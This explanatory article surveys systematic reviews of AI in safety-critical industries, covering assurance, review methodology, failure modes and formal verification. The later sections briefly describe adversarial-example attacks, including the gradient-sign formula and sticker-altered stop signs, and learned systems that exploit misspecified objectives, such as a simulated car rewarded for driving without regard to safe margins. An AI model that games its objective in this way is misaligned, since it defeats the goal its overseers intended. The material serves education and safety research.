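# Systematic reviews of AI in safety-critical industries: what they find about reliability, opacity and human oversight

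## What makes an industry safety-critical, and what learned software changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or grave damage to property or the environment. An industry is safety-critical when its everyday work depends on such systems. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee of the National Academies, lists examples that include flight controls in aviation, anti-lock brakes in road transport, radiation therapy machines in medicine, and emergency shutdown systems in nuclear power, as well as train braking, gas pipelines and chemical plants. Engineers in several of these industries now use software that learned its behaviour from data, for instance to read medical images or to find pedestrians in camera images. Thousands of studies touch on whether such software is fit for the work, and systematic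 reviews try to answer that question by combining the studies' results.

The older technology sets a high safety standard. In 2022 the fatality risk in commercial jet aviation was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go an average of about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### How engineers assure conventional software

No system is free of risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. They treat risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is. The tolerable level depends on the setting. As the National Academies committee points out, society accepts a different risk from a military aircraft than from the same aircraft in airline service.

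Engineers start with hazards, meaning events or states that can lead to harm. They judge how severe each one is and decide how often it may happen. For the most critical functions, the usual target is around one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, written 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023) convert this to roughly one failure every 114,000 years. US aviation law also has a version of this target in words, defining an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to see during the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type (FAA, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, 2024).

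Nobody can run a program for 114,000 years to check it, so engineers mostly control how they build software. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain that the car industry's rules rest on the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and that a riskier function needs more rigour. The rules they examined list 83 methods, from coding guidelines to measures of how much of the code the tests exercise. Engineers turn each hazard into a safety goal, refine the goal into software requirements, and write code to meet them. They check each step against the one before and derive tests from the requirements. An outsider can then trace a line of code back to the hazard that justifies it. A safety case sets out these links as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough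 for a stated use.

SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake for cars that runs only in a driving simulator, combines ordinary code with a learned part. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it and published it with a complete safety case for the learned part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). A simulated radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision, which for an object straight ahead is the distance divided by the closing speed. If this is under four seconds, the program moves on to the next check. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK has to handle, a car four seconds from a stationary person is about 78 metres away. An inspector can find the four-second threshold in the code, compare the corresponding distance with the car's braking distance, and test the program just above and just below the threshold.

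### What changes when a component learns

In SMIRK, the radar can detect an object in the way, but a camera and a learned component determine whether it is a person. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

Developers use learned software for tasks whose rules are hard to write. Salay and Czarnecki ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Part of that specification can be written as rules. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests a height limit of nine feet, which would filter out some false alarms. The rest has to come from examples. Developers collect images, mark the people in them, and let a training procedure adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its errors on those images become small. SMIRK's network has about 7.5 million such numbers and no line of code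 that defines a pedestrian.

Learned software still has requirements. Borg and colleagues began by identifying two hazards: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for no reason, which they call ghost braking. They then set numerical limits, allowing the component to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7% of images and to make false detections within 80 metres in at most 0.1%. The camera takes ten images a second, so the component can miss a pedestrian in one image and still detect them in the next. A further requirement limits misses within any run of five images. These limits specify how often the component must be right, but not what it must recognise.

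The data fill that gap, so the team wrote requirements for the data as well. The images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and both partly hidden and in full view. The box drawn around each person must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% too large in any dimension. A table links most of the safety requirements to the data requirements that support them, much as a conventional project links requirements to code. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) goes further and argues that image labelling needs its own written specification.

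The National Academies committee writes that for a learned component the specification "is a set of training examples". Salay and Czarnecki accept that examples serve as the specification in practice but deny that they are an adequate substitute for a written one. A written rule covers every case that fits its terms, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only the cases in it and may not be typical of the rest. Training cannot count as a check either, because it fits the model to those same examples. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of the verification and testing methods in the car industry's rules, weighted by how strongly the rules recommend each one, no longer apply without a specification.

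In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) show how much meeting a requirement depends on the training data. In a simulator, they connected a simple rule-based brake to a pedestrian detector trained on a general-purpose photo collection. The written requirement covered all pedestrians. The detector found adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brake. The team then retrained it on 1,000 labelled examples of children, without changing the requirement or the design of the network. In the scenarios that had failed, collisions in normal weather fell from 100% to 0%. Retraining on 50 examples made almost no difference. The test runs were few and all simulated, so the percentages are weak evidence of performance on real roads, but the experiment clearly revealed a gap in the original data.

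Engineers deal with conditions missing from the data partly by defining an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as road type, weather or phase of flight. SMIRK's domain covers only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues kept the only child figure in their simulator out of the training images, and the detector still found the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres. Beyond 80 metres, which they count as outside the domain, it found the child in 76% of images.

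Specifying a boundary does not stop a car from crossing it, and a network shown something unfamiliar will usually still produce an output. SMIRK therefore has a second learned component, which compares each image with the training data and rejects those that look too different. In independent testing, this cut false detections from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, enough to meet the limit. It also rejected real pedestrians, raising misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the 7% limit. SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected, so such a mistake lasts for the whole encounter.

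These percentages are far from 10⁻⁹. The National Academies committee makes the same point with ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. It puts the best accuracy at 97%, while safety engineers commonly expect a whole system to reach 99.9999999%. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is measured per picture and the second usually per hour of operation, but no sensible conversion would close so large a gap. The committee concludes that better learning alone will not close it either. The rest of the system has to compensate, for example through other sensors, checks on the component's output, or a person.

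### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

How much a component's error matters depends on what its output triggers. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an aircraft with a forward-facing camera and a learned detector for a certain airfield sign. When the software has found the sign in enough of the last 12 images, it either sends an alert to the flight warning system or applies the aircraft's brakes, depending on the design. The detector is the same in both designs, but a pilot who sees that an alert is false can ignore it, whereas false detections in the braking design can brake the aircraft directly.

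A system may act under a person's supervision, as when a car steers itself along a motorway while the driver watches the road and can take the wheel. It acts alone when nobody can correct it in time. The same product can do both. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but Borg and colleagues judge that the driver has no chance to counteract SMIRK when it brakes for something that isn't there.

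For cars there is a common scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an engineering association, and its six levels describe how a system and a person share the driving:

- **Level 0, no driving automation:** the driver does all the driving.
- **Level 1, driver assistance:** the system steers or controls speed, but not both. The driver does the rest and supervises.
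- **Level 2, partial driving automation:** the system steers and controls speed. The driver supervises throughout.
- **Level 3, conditional driving automation:** the system does all the driving in stated conditions. A person must take over when it requests this.
- **Level 4, high driving automation:** the system does all the driving in stated conditions and needs no person to take over within them.
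- **Level 5, full driving automation:** the system does all the driving in all conditions.

At Levels 1 and 2 the system acts under a driver's supervision, and at Levels 4 and 5 it acts alone. Level 3 is an awkward mixture, because the system drives unsupervised until it needs help. A level applies to the feature in use and not to the car, so one car can pass through several levels on one trip. It also describes the role the designers gave the driver, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 still has the job of watching it. Emergency braking has no level, because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. Borg and colleagues label SMIRK as Level 1, but SAE International expressly excludes such systems.

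### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI in these industries often run together three things that need separate evidence.

Reliability is how often a system does its job correctly in the conditions it is meant for. A component's reliability can differ from that of the whole system. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them because the person had started only 15 or 20 metres away.

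Another is opacity, the difficulty of telling from a model's internals why it gave a particular output. Even if a trained network returns the same output every time it receives the same image, nobody can read the reason off its millions of numbers. Salay and Czarnecki calculate that if a component has a full specification but an unreadable interior, 97% of the car industry's testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of its verification methods, which include reading through the code. Engineers can still measure what such a component does, but they can't inspect it for mistakes that the tests didn't trigger.

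Human oversight means people watching, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system while it is in use. Assessing it requires evidence about whether those people notice errors, have time to act, and do the right thing.

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. SMIRK's detector is accurate within its narrow domain but opaque. A rule such as "brake for anything upright that moves" would be easy to explain but wrong, since it would stop the car for a deer and hit a person standing still. A system that was both accurate and easy to understand could still act too fast for a driver to correct its rare errors.

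### Why an industry would want a systematic review

A systematic review finds, selects and summarises existing research by a search method stated in advance. Single studies in this field are narrow. SMIRK's detailed safety case, for example, covers one detector, one simulator and eight human figures, so an airline or a hospital could learn little from it about its own equipment. The studies are also numerous and scattered over several disciplines. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues call the literature "vast and fragmented", and a 2022 review by Tambon and colleagues drew on 217 studies on certification alone. A regulator or manufacturer who reads only a handful can easily end up with the encouraging ones, or with those a product's seller has picked out. Reviewers set their search method before they see the results, so they have less room to choose studies that suit them, and other people can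 repeat the search to see what they left out. But a review cannot supply evidence that nobody has gathered. If every study of a pedestrian detector took place in a simulator, a review of them all would not show how the detector performs on real roads.

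## How systematic reviews select and weigh the evidence

Reviewers can also miss evidence that does exist. They choose a question, turn it into a search string for databases of papers, screen the results, extract the same details from every paper they keep, appraise each paper's quality, and combine the findings. An error in an early step affects the later ones, so if the search misses a paper, reviewers never appraise it.

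Six reviews cover different aspects of AI in safety-critical industries. *Artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems* (Wang and Chung, 2021) surveys the AI techniques that researchers apply to such systems. *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022) gathers methods for showing that AI-based systems are safe, while *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on certification in transport. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) examines how people work with AI systems, and *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) looks at AI that catches people's mistakes. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues,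 2026) reviews AI for aviation safety.

| Review | Published | Sector | Question | Papers up to | Found | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chung | 2021 online, 2022 in print | Any | Which AI techniques do researchers apply in safety-critical systems? | 2020 | 3,087 | 92 |
| Tambon and colleagues | 2021 preprint, 2022 journal | Transport | What would it take to certify learned components? | September 2020 | 13,464 | 217 |
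| Silva Neto and colleagues | 2022 | Any | How can engineers show that an AI-based system is safe? | August 2022 | 5,090 | 329 |
| Bach and colleagues | 2023 preprint, 2024 journal | Any | What influences how people and AI systems interact, and how do researchers measure it? | 2023 | 640 | 24 |
| Gursel and colleagues | 2025 | Any | How can AI detect or reduce human error? | 2024 | Not reported | 58 |
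| Yiu and colleagues | 2026 | Aviation | Where do researchers use AI for aviation safety, and what stands in the way? | 2025 at the latest | 1,794 | 175 |

The numbers of papers found and kept are a poor guide to how strict the reviewers were. Tambon and colleagues kept 1.6% of their search results, but 11,912 of those results came from Google Scholar, which matches words anywhere in a document. Silva Neto and colleagues started counting after removing duplicates. Gursel and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive and give no starting total, so readers can't tell how many papers they excluded.

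### The question and the search string

Some of these reviewers ask whether AI is safe, and others ask whether it can make something else safer. Yiu and colleagues, for example, included only studies that used a model to improve flight safety or analyse accidents. A long list of such studies shows that the field is active, but not that the models are dependable enough to use in flight.

Silva Neto and colleagues used titles, abstracts and keywords to sort papers into overlapping groups. They placed 414 papers in a group on AI as a tool for safety analysis and 329 in a group on assuring the safety of AI itself. Another 487 described AI in safety-critical functions with no sign of a safety assessment. They read in full only the 329 papers on assuring the safety of AI.

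A search string joins terms with AND and OR. Yiu and colleagues required a term for AI, a term for aviation, and either "safety" or "accident". Search terms can also return irrelevant papers. When Tambon and colleagues searched for "certification", they got papers about educational certificates, and "certify" returned a thesis whose author had certified on the declaration page that the work was their own. To exclude such results, they searched only titles, abstracts and keywords where the database allowed it, and added words such as "automotive" and "avionic".

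A search string can also exclude relevant papers. Silva Neto and colleagues rejected any paper containing certain words, including "drug", "flood" and "asset", to keep out pharmaceutical research, disaster prediction and stock market analysis. Railway engineers commonly call their track and signals assets, so this filter could have removed a relevant railway paper before anyone read it.

The choice of databases also affects which papers a review finds. Yiu and colleagues searched only one, then followed citations to and from the papers they had selected, which added 17 more. Bach and colleagues searched four and followed no citations. Reviewers also disagree about whether to include preprints, which are posted before peer review. Silva Neto and colleagues excluded them on grounds of quality. Wang and Chung kept 11 after noticing that some of the more highly cited work was available as preprints.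 Excluding preprints ensures that every included paper has been peer reviewed, but in a field that moves this fast, it also leaves out some of the newest results.

### Screening and extraction

Screening papers takes more judgement than a review's totals suggest. Two members of Tambon's team independently read the titles and abstracts of 1,463 papers, and sometimes the introductions and conclusions. They agreed to reject 1,000 and accept 163, and disagreed about the other 300. They therefore agreed on about four in five papers, but most of that agreement came from easy rejections. Of the 463 papers that at least one reader accepted, both accepted only 35%. The two then met to settle their disagreements and accepted 86 of the 300. Another pair of readers might well have chosen a noticeably different set.

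A second reader at least exposes such disputes. Bach and colleagues had three people screen every paper separately, with a fourth to settle disagreements. They read 144 papers in full and excluded 120, mainly because the research had involved no actual users. In Silva Neto's team, one author led all the steps and discussed the results with others, which makes the lead author's errors more likely to go uncorrected.

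During extraction, reviewers fill in the same form for each paper, but a paper doesn't always contain what the form asks for. Bach and colleagues wanted to rate each AI system's maturity on a nine-step scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. None of the 24 papers gave a rating, so the reviewers assigned one themselves and chose the lower step when in doubt. To guard against misreading, Tambon and colleagues took the unusual step of sending sections of their draft to some of the researchers whose work they were describing and asking for corrections.

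### Wang and Chung, and the missing label

The choice of search terms can affect which papers a review finds. In a trial search, Wang and Chung found that many relevant papers never use the term "safety-critical", especially those published before 2015. Papers about process plants, or about the control systems of subsea blowout preventers (the valves that seal an oil well in an emergency), used "critical system", "system safety", or simply "system" instead. Wang and Chung therefore chose four terms for AI, four for qualities such as reliability, and four for the kind of system, and searched Google Scholar and the Web of Science for most of the 64 possible combinations.

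The reviewers kept 92 papers, one of which was a survey. They sorted the other 91 by technique and then grouped the techniques into three themes.

The first theme, interpretable methods, covers techniques whose reasoning a person can follow. Of its 38 papers, 35 are on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and engineers update the probabilities as evidence comes in. After an abnormal reading, for example, they can use the network to work out which part has probably failed. The other three papers, all by the same two researchers, cover decision trees and random forests, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests.

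The second theme, explaining model behaviour, has 45 papers on neural networks. Seventeen deal with mostly older and smaller networks, often by extracting readable rules from them or by arguing for their safety. The other 28 deal with deep networks, which have many layers, and all but one of these concern adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network get them wrong.

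The third theme, safe learning, has eight papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Because a trial can be dangerous, most of these papers propose ways to keep the system in states it can recover from.

Wang and Chung conclude that Bayesian networks and deep neural networks are the most widely used techniques, but this ranking partly reflects their search terms. Their four terms for AI included "Bayesian" and "neural network" but not "decision tree" or "reinforcement learning". Of the 91 papers, 80 are on techniques they had searched for by name. Their choice of terms was reasonable, because their trial search kept turning up papers on those techniques.

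The Bayesian papers also cover little about learned components. Most use a Bayesian network to analyse conventional equipment, and experts often supply the probabilities. In a related criticism, Silva Neto and colleagues object that Wang and Chung searched for dependability in general and so collected results about reliability and availability that have no direct bearing on safety.

Bach and colleagues dropped "safety critical" from their search string after pilot searches showed that it excluded too many relevant papers, probably because authors name their industry instead. Gursel and colleagues noticed the same gap. How a review searches strongly affects which industries it covers, even among reviews of AI where lives are at stake. Bach's team searched for "safety" or "safe", and 17 of their 24 papers came from healthcare. Wang and Chung restricted their search to computing, engineering,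 mathematics and systems science, and hardly any of their papers concern medicine. Their review features topics such as oil wells and image classifiers instead.

Wang and Chung recommend that authors use the term more often. They also recommend considering the whole life cycle of a system, doing more verification, and using formal methods more, which prove mathematically that software meets a requirement.

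### How reviewers judge quality

Engineering reviewers mostly sort methods into themes and count them. When they score papers, they tend to write their own scale. Tambon and colleagues gave each paper up to two points on seven general questions, such as whether it states its objective and discusses its limitations, and required at least seven points out of 14. A paper could pass with one of the two points on every question, and only 12 of 225 papers failed this test or a shorter one of relevance. Papers earn points for clear writing and sound method, but the questions only loosely test whether a study's design has distorted its result.

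Silva Neto and colleagues scored papers from 0 to 6 for how much they contributed to the review, and rated 115 of the 329 as low quality. They had included 73 of those 115 as a precaution because the abstracts left their subject unclear. "Low quality" here often means that a paper was off topic, and the number of papers that really inform the review is closer to 214 than to 329.

Medical reviewers more often grade risk of bias with a standard checklist. They use QUADAS-2 to judge whether a study of a diagnostic test could mislead because of how it chose patients, ran the test, established the true diagnosis, or timed the steps. PROBAST, which Mallett, Wolff and colleagues presented in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), covers similar questions about the participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis behind a model that predicts or diagnoses a condition.

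A risk-of-bias checklist can change how a reader interprets good results. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) judged 22 of 29 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias. The most common problem was patient selection. Some studies, for instance, compared people already known to have lupus with a group unlike the patients a clinic would test. A model can do well on that comparison but much worse on the uncertain cases where a doctor would want help.

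The checklists also have gaps. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) points out that QUADAS-2 was not designed for AI and may miss data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into training and inflates the score. Newer versions are meant to address such gaps. PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, divided between how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. Older studies often lack the details it requires, so *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the original PROBAST, on the grounds that the new one would probably measure mainly poor reporting.

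Some reviewers now also use AI for grading. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (2026) used ChatGPT to help find the relevant passages and to suggest ratings, which two people then checked.

### Pooling results

Medical reviewers can sometimes combine results in a meta-analysis, because many diagnostic studies report the same measure, such as sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. The usual method gives each study's result a weight of 1 / (v + τ²), where v is the uncertainty of that study's estimate and τ² is the variation between studies. More precise studies get more weight, but the weights become more even as the studies disagree more.

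*Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in oral squamous cell carcinoma detection* (Jodalli, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) is an umbrella review, which is a review of reviews. The team found 15 reviews of AI for detecting this common mouth cancer and pooled the results of six. The combined sensitivity was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.99). Chance could not explain about 85% of the variation between the six results, so 0.90 does not describe any particular product. The figure also depends on which reviews qualified. The team left out a seventh, which reported a sensitivity of only 0.43, because it gave too little statistical detail.

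Reviewers of engineering research can rarely pool results, because the papers report different kinds of results. One paper proves a property of a small network, another measures how much of a network its tests exercise, and a third counts errors on altered photographs. Reviewers can report how many papers address a problem, but that number shows how much attention the problem has received, not how much progress researchers have made on it.

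Medical reviewers have better appraisal tools, but many use them badly, so formal appraisal does not by itself make their reviews reliable. AMSTAR-2, a 16-item checklist for judging reviews, marks them down for faults such as not justifying the exclusion of studies. Jodalli and colleagues had high confidence in only three of the 15 reviews they covered. *Artificial intelligence support for diagnosis of neurodevelopmental disorders during childhood* (Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez, 2026) applied a slightly adapted version of the checklist to 64 reviews and rated 80% of them critically low, the bottom grade.

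### Counting the same paper twice

The "kept" column in the table adds up to 895, but those are not 895 independent papers. For example, Wang and Chung's review and the one by Silva Neto and colleagues both discuss Kurd and Kelly's early work on neural networks for controlling aircraft engines. If several reviews agree because they draw on the same studies, their agreement adds little evidence. *Repurposing landscape of N-acetylcysteine*, a review of research on a drug, gives the example of three reviews that look like a lot of evidence but include only the same ten studies.

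The corrected covered area measures this overlap. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity*, a dental umbrella review, credits the method to Pieper and colleagues (2014) and gives the formula as

(N − r) / (rc − r)

where N is the total number of inclusions, r the number of distinct papers and c the number of reviews. The top line counts repeats, meaning every appearance of a paper after its first. The bottom line is the largest possible number of repeats, which would occur if every review included every paper. Suppose that three reviews include 100 distinct papers and have 130 inclusions between them. There are 130 − 100 = 30 repeats out of a possible 300 − 100 = 200, so the overlap is 15%. By the usual thresholds, up to 5% is slight, 6 to 10% moderate, 11 to 15% high, and anything above that very high.

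Jodalli and colleagues swapped r and c in the overlap formula. They counted 341 inclusions, which they estimated came from about 241 distinct papers, and calculated an overlap of 9.06%, which is moderate. The correct calculation is (341 − 241) / (241 × 15 − 241), or about 3.0%, which is slight. Their summary also describes the 341 inclusions as 341 primary studies, which overstates the number of papers by roughly 100.

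A low corrected covered area can hide heavy overlap between a few reviews, because the measure averages over all of them. If two of 15 reviews covered the same 20 papers, and the other 13 each covered 20 papers found in no other review, the figure would be about 0.5%, even though one of the two identical reviews adds no new papers. The measure also doesn't detect separate papers that rely on the same data. Tambon and colleagues found that the most popular test data came from a few public image collections, including one of handwritten digits, so even papers with no authors in common may be repeating much the same test.

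### How old the evidence is

The evidence in a review is always older than the review's publication date suggests. Researchers test a system, then write it up and wait for a journal to accept the paper. After reviewers close their search, their own article goes through the same process. Silva Neto and colleagues were quick, publishing less than four months after their search in August 2022. Tambon and colleagues stopped searching in September 2020, and their journal article came out in April 2022. Umbrella reviews add a further delay because they draw on other reviews. Jodalli and colleagues published theirs in September 2026, and it covered reviews that had appeared by September 2025, whose own studies were older still.

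Expert reports also rely on dated evidence. The National Academies committee published its report in 2025 and describes it as a snapshot of knowledge at the end of 2024, but some of its evidence is older, such as the 97% figure for image recognition, which comes from a 2019 paper.

The delay matters a great deal for claims about what AI can do in late 2026. In the review by Yiu and colleagues, the first aviation safety paper based on a large language model dates from 2022, and such papers made up 28% of the 2024 total. The searches by Tambon's and Silva Neto's teams ended before ChatGPT came out, so the absence of such systems from their reviews is not evidence for or against them. The National Academies committee was judging the models of 2024 when it wrote that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, fall short of safety standards. How far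 a reader can rely on a statement that AI "cannot yet" do something therefore depends on the date of the search behind it.

Other claims go out of date more slowly. The argument that training examples do not fully specify how a system should behave applies whichever network is trained on them, and a study of how people respond to wrong advice may still apply when the advice comes from a better model. Statements about rules, however, can become outdated on the day a regulator publishes a new one. Evidence from operation takes years to build up. A model released in the autumn of 2026 may pass tests that every system in these reviews failed, but it has almost no service record to review.

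## Why learned components fail, and how much testing can show

A test shows how a component behaves on the test inputs, but engineers need to know how it will behave in service. The two can differ because conditions have changed since developers collected their data, or because the test score measured the wrong thing. Even a fair test with a perfect result may be far too short to reveal failures as rare as those that matter in an aircraft.

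### Unfamiliar and rare inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A typical case is a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses this case to illustrate covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. The network should still identify a pedestrian after dark, but its training data contained few similar images. The machine can also cause a shift, for instance when a lens blurs or a worn mounting lets the camera vibrate.

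Hospitals have the same problem when they change equipment. According to the National Academies committee, models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, which is one reason for external validation. The committee also describes a racing drone that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. The human champions won easily after a small change to the track.

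Learned components can fail on rare events even when conditions haven't changed. Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic sign detector for a car sold in Europe. Chinese signs are outside its operational design domain, so the manufacturer can exclude them by keeping the car in Europe. But the domain does include rare European signs, which the network may never learn because so few training images show them. Collecting more data helps only slowly, since if a sign appears in one image in 100,000, a million images will contain about ten examples. Some events are also too dangerous to stage for training images.

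In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed the braking.

### Small changes and misplaced confidence

Tambon and colleagues give the formula for one of the earliest methods of making adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a network:

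x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x̃ the altered one, and L the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The attacker uses only that direction and changes every pixel by the same tiny amount, ε. No pixel changes enough for a person to notice, but thousands of these changes together can change the network's answer.

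Attackers can also do this with physical objects. In 2018 researchers put specially designed stickers on stop signs, which made a vision model classify the signs as speed limit signs. Others have altered medical scans in ways radiologists can't see, causing a model to misdiagnose. Tambon and colleagues report that even small amounts of ordinary noise and image corruption can cause errors without an attacker. The attacks show that a model can misclassify an input very similar to one it gets right, but not how often this will happen to a car or a scanner in normal use.

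A wrong answer would do less harm if the model flagged it as uncertain. Most classifiers give each category a score, and the scores add up to 1. They can be read as probabilities only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Because the scores add up to 1 even when no category fits, an unfamiliar object can get a high score for the wrong category. Researchers have proved mathematically that this overconfidence occurs in a common family of networks. Language models can show a similar fault. The National Academies committee mentions medical summaries in which a model presented made-up information as fact.

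### Scores that miss the safety goal

Training reduces whatever error the developers chose to measure, by any means that works. Tambon and colleagues describe a detector for electric-car charging posts that sometimes picked out the wrong objects. Its developers found that the network responded strongly to pedestrians in the background, and they corrected this by adding training images of pedestrians with no charging post.

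In reinforcement learning, the developers' choice of reward has the same effect. In one study in the review, researchers rewarded a simulated car for driving forward without crashing. The reward did not account for the margins that prevent collisions, so passing another car with ten centimetres to spare would earn as much as leaving two metres.

Measures of how thorough testing is can mislead too. For neural networks, researchers replaced the usual measure, the share of code that the tests run, with the share of neurons that the test inputs activate. Critics point out that a test set can easily activate a high share of neurons in a network that remains fragile.

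### The position in 2022, and later work

Tambon and colleagues found that researchers had made uneven progress on these problems. Robustness and verification were studied most often, but only 14 of the 217 papers proposed a direct way to certify a learned component. Only about a fifth of the datasets came from driving or aviation.

The firmest results concerned robustness, meaning how well a model performs on altered or unfamiliar inputs. A common defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly, but this gives evidence only about the kinds of attack the researchers tried. Other researchers looked for a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A small L guarantees that small alterations have small effects. Finding the exact value is computationally intractable for neural networks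 in general, so researchers calculate an upper limit instead, which may be too far above the true value to be useful.

The reviewers distinguished two sources of uncertainty, noise in the data and gaps in what the model has learned. More examples can fill the gaps but can't remove the noise. One way to estimate the gaps is to run the same input several times with random parts of the network switched off and see how much the answers vary. Nobody knows the true uncertainty, so engineers can check such estimates only by seeing whether high uncertainty tends to accompany errors.

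Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs that are too unlike the training data. Researchers usually tested a detector by training on one image collection, such as handwritten digits, and checking whether it rejected pictures from another. A detector that passes this test may still miss fog or a fallen tree. None of the methods came with a guarantee about how often an unfamiliar input would get through, which is the most important number for a safety engineer.

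In safe reinforcement learning, one promising approach placed a separate check after the learned component to block dangerous actions. In a lane-merging simulation, this cut collisions to almost zero over the period tested, but the researchers had not tried it in real traffic. Most of the mathematical guarantees applied to toy problems or simple control tasks. The reviewers also warned against relying on a second learned model to keep the first one safe.

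Later work has done more to extend the methods than to strengthen the guarantees. The racing drone was a real aircraft, but it lost on the altered track, which shows that skill in one setting still doesn't guarantee skill in the next. Hodge and colleagues place out-of-distribution detection throughout a system's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring in service, so that it can support a safety case. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ended in 2024, still calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in models. Progress is easiest to trace in formal verification, because researchers hold a competition in it every year.

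### What a mathematical proof covers

Testing checks one input at a time, while formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many. The engineer specifies the region and a condition that the output must meet. A program then tries to prove that the condition always holds, or to find a counterexample.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output of a very small network never exceeds 1.5. The network takes one number x between −1 and 1 and has two neurons, which compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). The output is y = a + b.

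The program first uses the limits on x to calculate limits for the rest of the network. Both a and b must lie between 0 and 1, so y can be at most 2. That doesn't prove the condition, because the calculation includes the case where a and b are both 1, which can't happen. The program therefore splits the range of x at zero. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every allowed value of x, so the proof is complete.

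Programs for real networks combine the same two steps, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. Each neuron of this type can be on or off, and each one that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases to check. Thirty undecided neurons allow up to about a billion combinations. Good programs avoid checking most of them, but they still run out of time on hard problems.

One of the best-known early programs in Tambon's review handled only networks built from neurons like those above. The winner of the 2026 neural network verification competition also handles recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind large language models. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification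 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem.

Many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that were off by a small tolerance, so in principle one program could prove a condition, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly before it could overturn a proof. A network running on real hardware can still give a slightly different output from the idealised network in the proof.

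A more basic limit of formal proofs is the choice of which property to prove. For image networks, engineers usually prove local robustness, which means that if no pixel in a particular photograph changes by more than a set amount, the classification stays the same. The proof doesn't show that the classification is right. It also covers only that photograph and its near copies, and fog or a pedestrian in an unusual pose can change the pixels by far more than the set amount.

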